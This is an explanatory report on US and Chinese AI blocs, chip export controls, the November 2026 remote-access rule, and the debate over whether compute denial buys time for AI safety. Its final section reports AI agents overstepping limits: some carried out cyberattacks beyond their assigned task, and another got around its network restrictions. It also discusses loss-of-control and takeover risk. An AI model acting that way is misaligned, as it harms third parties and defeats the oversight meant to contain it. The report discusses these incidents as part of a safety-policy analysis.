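# AI Blocs and Compute Denial: The Risk of Surveillance and Authoritarian Rule, and the Dispute over Catastrophic Risk

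## What is meant by a world of AI blocs and compute denial?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from AI chips, high-end processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are installed by the thousand in data centres. Compute denial is a state's policy of deliberately keeping a rival, or the rival's companies, from buying AI chips, obtaining the equipment to make them, or renting remote access to them in another country's data centres. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

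An AI bloc is a group of states that share chips, models and rules under a leading power and restrict what outsiders can get. Two candidates now exist, one around Washington and one around Beijing. Some writers fear that the two will harden, deny each other computing power, and drift into surveillance and authoritarian rule. This fear concerns the medium term, meaning here the years when a few states hold the most capable AI and none has unchallengeable dominance. Writers often conflate it with the separate fear that one state will win outright.

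Denying technology to rivals is a practice older than AI. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses export controls, which are rules that forbid selling listed goods abroad without a licence, for frontier AI, the most capable models of their time. It treats COCOM as a precedent and finds that the new element is what is being controlled.

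### Why governments reach for chips

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. A government that wants to slow a rival, or to regulate its own developers, could in principle act on any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for acting on compute. Its nineteen authors include staff of OpenAI and of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

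Half of their case is that compute matters. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and building ever larger clusters. They kept doing so because larger training runs produced better models. Researchers have measured "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size rise. The figures in this paragraph end in 2023.

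The other half is that governments can actually get hold of compute. Sastry and colleagues name four properties. Large clusters are detectable: one cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before anyone counted the cooling. Chips are excludable, since whoever has the machine can disconnect a user, and two users cannot run the same processor at full capacity at the same moment. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations per second each performs. And very few companies make them. The authors grade the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

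| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgments, not measurements, but the supply chain supports the top mark for concentration. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades to develop. The newest AI chips also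 carry high-bandwidth memory in the same package. An editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026), points out that South Korea dominates advanced memory. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning it is controlled by so few suppliers that closing it cuts off everyone downstream. Sastry and colleagues warn that the market shares they cite could change.

Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. It kept classifying strong encryption as a munition, but academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions. *Sovereign by necessity?* identifies the same problem in open-weight models,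 whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them.

A government that controls chips has considerable control over who can train large models and who can serve them to millions of users, but less over other AI development and use. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips. Some specialised models with dangerous abilities also need little compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect such improvements eventually to put even superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within reach of widely available hardware. If they are right, compute denial works only for a limited time, and anyone arguing for it has to explain what the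 denying state will do with that time.

### How well the word "bloc" fits

The American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished systems. It has 26 signatories. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, began in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 with 29 founding members and has since grown to 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia.

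Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO yet matches the definition given above. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and American export law restricts access to compute regardless of who signs it. WAICO requires only that its members be sovereign states, has no budget mechanism, and sets no binding standards, according to *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026), an opinion article in Daily Sabah. The article adds that Pax Silica deals with material resources and WAICO with norms, so a state can side with Washington on chips and with Beijing on rules. Kazakhstan, for example, has joined both.

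It may be getting harder for countries to take part in both blocs. *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the State Department has declared that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it takes a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. For now, countries have only partly divided into blocs, so the term is partly a forecast.

### Three policies with the same tools

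People use the language of chip control for three policies that differ in whom they target and in whether the target agrees.

Compute denial is a state's attempt to leave a particular rival with less AI than it would otherwise have, without the rival's consent. American controls on chips for China are the main case.

Non-proliferation targets everyone outside a small group. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), much as governments once did with uranium. Between superpowers, including the US and China, they rely on deterrence, with each side ready to sabotage any project by the other that bids for dominance. In their scheme, the two countries have a common interest in non-proliferation and could pursue it while remaining rivals. Restrictions on outsiders can also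 cover the models themselves. Financial Express reported in *What is WAICO?* (2026) that the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models on June 12, 2026. These controls reached well beyond China.

Mutual limits are restrictions that rivals accept for themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that signatories give up research that advances AI capabilities and research into making AI chips that nobody can track. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives examples of specific terms. An agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research ability.

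Compute denial is easily confused with nonproliferation and with agreed limits on compute, because they share tools and vocabulary. A register of who owns which chips would help a government to deny chips to a rival, catch a smuggler who supplies terrorists, or check that a treaty partner is complying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the October 2022 controls as the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime", although their chief target was a leading AI power. The distinction still matters for enforcement, because a state that has agreed to a limit can let inspectors in, while a state under denial has strong reasons to hide its compute. The denying side must then find out what that state has by other means.

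### From misuse to China

In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo gives an account of how a general idea about preventing misuse became a policy aimed at one country. He wants the controls loosened, which may affect how he tells this history.

According to Triolo, two lines of thought came together. The first was compute governance, which developed among people worried about AI safety. He traces it to early papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on openness in AI development, and to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. The second was an interest among Washington policymakers in "choke point technologies". Triolo gives a large role in this to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, several of whose former officials went on to shape export policy in the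 Biden administration. In 2021 and 2022, he writes, a general concern about misuse became a concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach human-level AI first. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, tied advanced computing to national security in a speech in the autumn of 2022, and the sweeping export controls followed that October.

Triolo's account is right about the continuity of people on the safety side, since Brundage and Avin also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Its link to Bostrom is weak. In the passage Triolo quotes, Bostrom judges that a small group is more likely to gain a large advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from controlling most of the world's computing power, which gives little support for controlling chips. The most important step, from the safety researchers' ideas to Sullivan's decision, rests on Triolo's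 word about who influenced whom. Governments had denied technology to rivals for decades and did not need AI safety researchers to suggest it. Triolo does show how easily a tool designed for non-proliferation can be used for denial.

### The fear as a chain of claims

The argument that chip controls lead to authoritarian rule depends on five claims: denying compute requires enforcement, enforcement requires monitoring, rivalry gives governments an excuse for secrecy and emergency power, the denied side builds a closed system of its own, and AI makes the result hard to undo. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, and the whole argument is less likely to hold than it seems. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it (an invented figure), all five would hold about one time in three.

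Few people dispute that denial needs enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues call for governments to keep chips from rogue actors by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and building geolocation into the chips. A state that wanted to deny chips to a rival would need much the same measures. It is less clear how far the monitoring has to go. Counting chips in large data centres means watching a modest number of companies, but inspecting what customers compute on those chips is far more intrusive. Sastry and colleagues discuss both, list privacy threats and the concentration of power among the risks of their proposals, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

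A government can invoke a foreign rival to silence critics even without export controls, so secrecy and emergency power are closer to a second path to authoritarian rule, largely independent of chip monitoring. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing tends to promote secrecy and makes robust public debate about the risks harder. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. But they also observe that today's competition is less secretive than the nuclear arms race was.

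*Sovereign by necessity?* concludes from earlier export controls that the mere possibility of being denied access drove both allies and rivals to build alternatives. Those alternatives need not be closed to other countries. China currently offers other countries mainly cheap, open-source AI, and WAICO presents itself as open to all. A Chinese supply chain without American parts is easy to foresee, but it doesn't follow that it would shut others out or be more repressive because of the denial.

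The last link relies most on a different scenario. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but they are describing a state that has already won a strategic monopoly. In the medium term, no state has one, and each bloc still faces a powerful competitor. Whether repression could become permanent under those conditions requires a separate argument.

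### Two opposite claims about catastrophe

Even someone who accepts the whole argument might think compute denial is justified if it prevents something worse. The disasters at issue are war between great powers and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

One camp holds that denying compute to rivals gains time. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that, with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed later that year that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply chain and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported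 its strategy.

The other camp holds that denial provokes the dangers it is meant to avert. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race, a country's rival may overtake it, the competition may lead to war, and everyone may lose control of the technology in the hurry. Triolo adds that chips create a further danger, because if Beijing believed that American firms were nearing human-level AI on processors made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have.

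The case against racing does not automatically count against denial, because a state could withhold chips from a rival and also slow down its own developers. The camps disagree about whether a state would do both. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a government using its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration intends to do so. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. If it is not, a lead over China is less urgent than its advocates suppose. Rendall and colleagues also worry that talk of a race could push Beijing into one.

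## How far have states already gone, and how much compute is really denied?

American controls cover the sale of chips to China and now also who may rent time on advanced chips in almost every country except the United States itself. Chinese companies have nevertheless kept getting American compute by renting it in Southeast Asia and, US investigators suspect, by smuggling. China restricts minerals that chipmakers need, though it has suspended its harshest measures while the two presidents negotiate.

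### American controls before November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued its first controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says one aim was to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off their high-end chips. According to CSIS, the controls cover all of China and not only its armed forces because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes the best commercial AI available to the military. Controls on military buyers alone would therefore not work.

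The first version of the controls had loopholes. BIS had relied heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, but manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed could change after the sale. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that the drafters underestimated how far a developer could get by connecting large numbers of weaker chips. They also underestimated Chinese manufacturing. In September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone was found to contain a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, although the controls set the threshold at 14 to 16 nanometres (a smaller number means more advanced circuitry).

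On October 17, 2023, BIS issued further rules that it said were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. In December 2024, it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also added 140 companies to its Entity List, by the count in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Anyone who wants to sell controlled American goods to a company on this trade blacklist needs a licence and will probably not get one.

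The most ambitious American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last days. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to AI chips, countries under a US arms embargo almost none, and everyone else a limited supply. The rule also controlled the export of some trained models. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement, which came eighteen months later.

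Meanwhile, in January 2026, the administration loosened the controls to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, subject to checks on the customers. The H200 matches the H100 on the US government's measure of processing power and has more memory. Chinese companies ordered few, partly because Beijing was pressing them to buy domestic chips. China's shortage of American compute is therefore partly the result of its own policy, and attributing all of it to Washington overstates the effect of the controls.

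### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced the replacement rule on November 15, filed it the next day, and put it into force on November 19, the day President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Unusually, the announcement credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line.

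The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to ship such chips to a third country "for" a company headquartered in China, but that requirement did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers remotely.

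The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

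TPP stands for total processing performance. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 is roughly 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750.

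With the H100's more exact rating of 15,832, the 758th chip crosses the line. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the same sum for newer hardware:

| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

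This is not much compute. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues estimate, 758 H100s need about one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The two limits don't measure quite the same thing, because the Diffusion Rule's limit applied to what one customer bought, while the new one applies to what all the restricted customers of a data centre can use between them.

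An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting work between buildings, because the count covers "linked data centres" that share resources and workloads. A supplier cannot claim ignorance either, because it must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knew. The duty also applies to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator who starts using installed chips to serve restricted companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change.

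Data centres that were already providing this much compute to restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. After that they face unspecified "future export restrictions". Legal 500's law firm guide *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that nobody has explained what happens to an operator who applies in time but receives no licence.

To curb smuggling, the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because BIS sees a higher risk that someone there will pass them on. The United Arab Emirates kept the favourable terms it received in July 2026, under which BIS presumes it will approve most applications and lets some listed companies buy without a licence. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them made abroad,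 because foreign chip factories have fewer ways to show that such chips fall outside the controls.

There are two main exceptions. First, buyers in the five countries need no country licence if they have an American headquarters or parent and the supplier files monthly reports. The data-centre threshold still applies to them, so an American-owned facility in Malaysia cannot freely rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. The second exception covers data centres that provide compute to restricted companies only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese shopping or video platform could keep renting chips abroad to recommend products or videos, but not to generate text or images.

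The rule is also not a complete ban, since BIS will judge data-centre applications case by case. It does not cover renting chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, provided it did not join them into one system. That would be adequate for serving users of a finished model but poorly suited to a large training run.

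The rule's legal footing is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. It now holds that the 2023 wording already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites violators to report themselves. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access, passed the House of Representatives on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for everything in the rule, and a court could still strike down part of it.

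The same document formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, along with its general control on exporting model weights, the trained parameters of a model. The US government had never enforced that control, and dropped it while tightening its restrictions on compute.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips and rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it also diverted chips into China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export law.

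For two years the investigation had little visible result. In November 2026 news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang resigned, and Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had still not blacklisted Megaspeed. The department blacklisted it on November 23, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang at Trump's urging. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that the department also blacklisted a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba and five other entities that day. Alibaba denies having diverted any restricted chips.

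The affair is weak evidence of how many chips reach China illegally, because the authorities have proved nothing in public and their suspicions don't include a quantity. It is better evidence about enforcement. These were the first names the department had added to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and it added them only after a scandal about something else. The department has also held off listing DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, and the memory manufacturer CXMT. Export controls deny less compute than their text suggests when officials hesitate to apply them.

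Governments in the region have also begun to act. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The US Commerce Department has threatened to impose import restrictions and further blacklisting on countries that tolerate evasion.

### How much compute China has

Renting is easier to estimate than smuggling, since most of it was done openly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh relays these figures from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If they are about right, Chinese companies now rent one unit of compute abroad for every three they have at home, and a year from now they will rent one for every two.

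The November rule could immediately cut Chinese companies' compute by roughly a quarter at most, if it ended all foreign rental and nothing replaced it. The actual loss should be smaller, given the exceptions, the licences BIS may grant and the rentals below the threshold. But the rule could affect the most advanced models more than average if companies reserve their rented chips for training and run everyday services on weaker chips at home.

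The estimate also shows why a country's share of compute is hard to measure. Counting chips by location assigns those in Malaysia to Malaysia even when a Chinese developer is using them, so it understates the compute available to Chinese developers, and the error grows as they rent more. Counting by user assigns these chips to China, but it depends on rental contracts that outsiders rarely see.

The developers' use of American chips is also disputed. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States bars the export of these chips, the generation after the H100, to China. Nobody has confirmed DePue's claim. Even if it is true, it would not prove smuggling, because the companies could have rented the chips outside China.

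Chinese chips are the other substitute. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, with a target of 2027. Most other large Chinese technology companies still train their main models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and switching would require them to rewrite a lot of code. One company's plan is far from a national replacement, and until V5 exists, it shows intention more than ability. Trump seems to expect the substitution to succeed. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that on November 20 he said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept none going at all, but that the Chinese would then make their own.

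Chinese models trail American ones, as one would expect if compute denial were working well, but not by a wide margin. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the leading American models than earlier open models had, at a much lower price. In September it scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. This gap does not convert neatly into months, and it is an imperfect measure of denial because Chinese developers may have trained on American chips and may also have made up for missing chips with better algorithms. Kimi K3 did well enough that US policymakers discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds. A source at a Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there fear a ban on downloading them.

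### China's restrictions

China has less control over finished AI chips than the United States but more over some of the materials in them. In December 2024, just after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and imposed stricter checks on graphite. In April 2025, after Trump's tariffs, it put export controls on seven rare earth elements, and widened them that October.

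The threat is serious because buyers have few alternatives. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, though only 36 percent of its mined antimony. These US Geological Survey figures appear in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), which credits the Chinese controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

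Beijing has used the ban mostly for bargaining. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea. On November 24, 2026, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). American buyers still need ordinary export licences, and the ban on sales to the US military remains in force. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said China had paused the restrictions specific to the United States without dismantling the system behind them. Beijing could therefore resume the ban quickly.

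China called the November chip rule a violation of what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures. On November 30 it announced that it would require export licences for advanced legged robots, their joints and related software from December 29. The rules cover machines with military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Chinese companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, and The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the licensing as a response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The licensing doesn't reduce anyone's compute, but it extends the contest from the parts of AI where the United States leads to one where China leads.

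### Blocs that overlap, and rivals that talk

The November rule gives members of Pax Silica no consistent advantage. Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign it, yet Singapore is one of the five countries where BIS now sees a special risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli chip designers cannot get the "authorized" status that lets a factory ship their advanced chips without a licence. Trump has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did so, partners would have to rely more on compute inside the United States, which Washington could cut off more easily.

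The rivals have kept meeting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders agreed to the channel at their September 2026 summit. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the chip rule was filed. There Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules for AI, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

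According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. On November 20, the day after he had argued against regulation, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He didn't say what they would contain or when negotiations would start. An agreement between two governments is compatible with rejecting global rules, but so far this one consists of statements of intent and has not loosened any chip controls.

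Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen talks the friendliest of the year but didn't expect them to change relations substantively. Other analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* think Xi is relying on Trump personally to hold back the officials who want tighter controls. This may not work for long, because a new Congress takes office in January 2027 and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter enforcement.

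Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. As early as July, sources told Patrick (2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*) that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda and treating it as a setting for the two leaders. They will have little time to turn good relations into agreed terms before the trade truce and China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls both run out on January 10. The suspension of the minerals ban ends on January 27, and the data centres that serve Chinese companies reach their licensing deadline three weeks later.

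## Why do some hold that denying compute makes the world safer?

Washington justifies its chip controls mainly on the grounds that AI could help China's armed forces. Writers who fear a catastrophe from AI itself defend compute denial by arguing that a country well ahead of its rivals can be careful without falling behind, that fewer holders of dangerous AI means fewer chances of disaster, and that no dictatorship should get powerful AI first.

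### Slowing down without being overtaken

A developer that delays a model for safety work may lose its place to one that doesn't. If the two are a few weeks apart, neither can delay for long without falling behind. A developer that is a year ahead can spend months on testing and still be in front. Withholding chips from the rival is a way to create that lead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei calls the lead gained by denying China chips a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He expects it to last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own advanced chips. A lead over China would not stop American companies from racing each other, so he also wants common legal rules for them.

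The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, has a more specific version called Plan B, or "burn the lead". *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the group, describes the US government taking charge without a strong international agreement and building a lead of at least a year. American developers would then build the most capable artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at essentially all mental work) that they could still control. They would use up the lead by having these systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The plan is attractive because many copies of such a system could work at once, so a year might yield far more research than human scientists could do alone. The government would also sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, including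 Chinese ones.

Marsh prefers Plan A, an agreement with China that both sides can verify, and thinks it would carry roughly half the risk of a takeover by AI or by a dictator. Although he ranks Plan B above leaving matters to the companies, which he considers the most likely course, he is unsure whether export controls on chips do more good than harm. They would help Plan B if AGI came soon, but they encourage smuggling, which makes a later agreement harder to verify, and they push China to build its own chip industry. He thinks controls on chipmaking equipment seem more promising because they hold that industry back.

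### How long a lead would last

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose one side has R times the compute of the other, and both increase their compute g-fold every year. The weaker side starts with 1/R of the leader's compute and has g^t/R after t years. It reaches the level at which the leader started when g^t/R = 1, so the lead in years is

t = ln R ÷ ln g.

If the leader has five times as much compute as its rival and both sides' compute grows fivefold a year, the lead is 12 months. If both sides also have improving algorithms that make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), and the lead falls to about seven months.

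These growth rates are close to published estimates. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) writes that the compute used to train notable models doubles every five and a half months, and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. With a fivefold compute advantage, her figures give a lead of between seven and eight months. The fivefold advantage is an assumption, and the table shows how the lead changes with it.

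| Leader's compute advantage | Lead at 5-fold yearly growth | Lead at 15-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 15 times | 20 months | 12 months |
| 225 times | 40 months | 24 months |

The lead grows only with the logarithm of the compute advantage. At 15-fold growth a year, each doubling of the advantage adds about three months, and the one-year lead that Plan B requires takes a 15-fold advantage. The same formula suggests that the November 2026 rule on remote access would extend the American lead by five to six weeks if it cut Chinese companies' compute by a quarter, the largest immediate cut it could make.

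All this is an illustration, not a forecast. Companies divide a country's chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers, so the whole stock does not go into one training run. If five American companies shared the national stock equally while China put all its chips into one project, a fivefold national advantage would give no American company a lead.

Methods also leak, though not always at once. The seven-month figure assumes that the rival gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does. If each took six months to reach the rival, the lead would be nearly ten months. If the rival could also train its model on the leader's outputs (distillation), the lead could be shorter than seven months. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key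 ideas would get out even under wartime security. Rival teams would stay close behind, so he rejects plans that put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. His objection applies directly to Plan B. But if the leader stopped advancing, its rivals would have less to copy and might catch up more slowly than the formula implies.

The measured lag has at times been shorter than seven months. Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1 came out. This is only one pair of models, and release dates don't show when each company finished its work. Egan expects the gap to widen as the controls take effect. If it stayed near four months, that would leave much less time than Plan B requires.

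### Whether a leader would spend the time

In January 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment.

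Anthropic's CEO said a slowdown must be conditional on not letting China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also asked for tighter restrictions on chips. In a television interview reported by Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026), he said the hardest dilemma was that China or others might refuse to slow down while Western companies did. This is the argument for using a lead over China to slow down, which his own company would also have to do.

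The companies have slowed down a little. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause until it had better safeguards.

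These pauses show that leading companies will sometimes accept delay, which sceptics of Plan B might have doubted, but they are weak evidence that a leader would use a long lead to work on safety. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of the seven months in the example, and the companies were reacting to incidents, not following a plan that depended on how far behind China was. Anthropic's firmest commitment in September was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which makes its conduct easier to check but doesn't limit how fast it develops AI.

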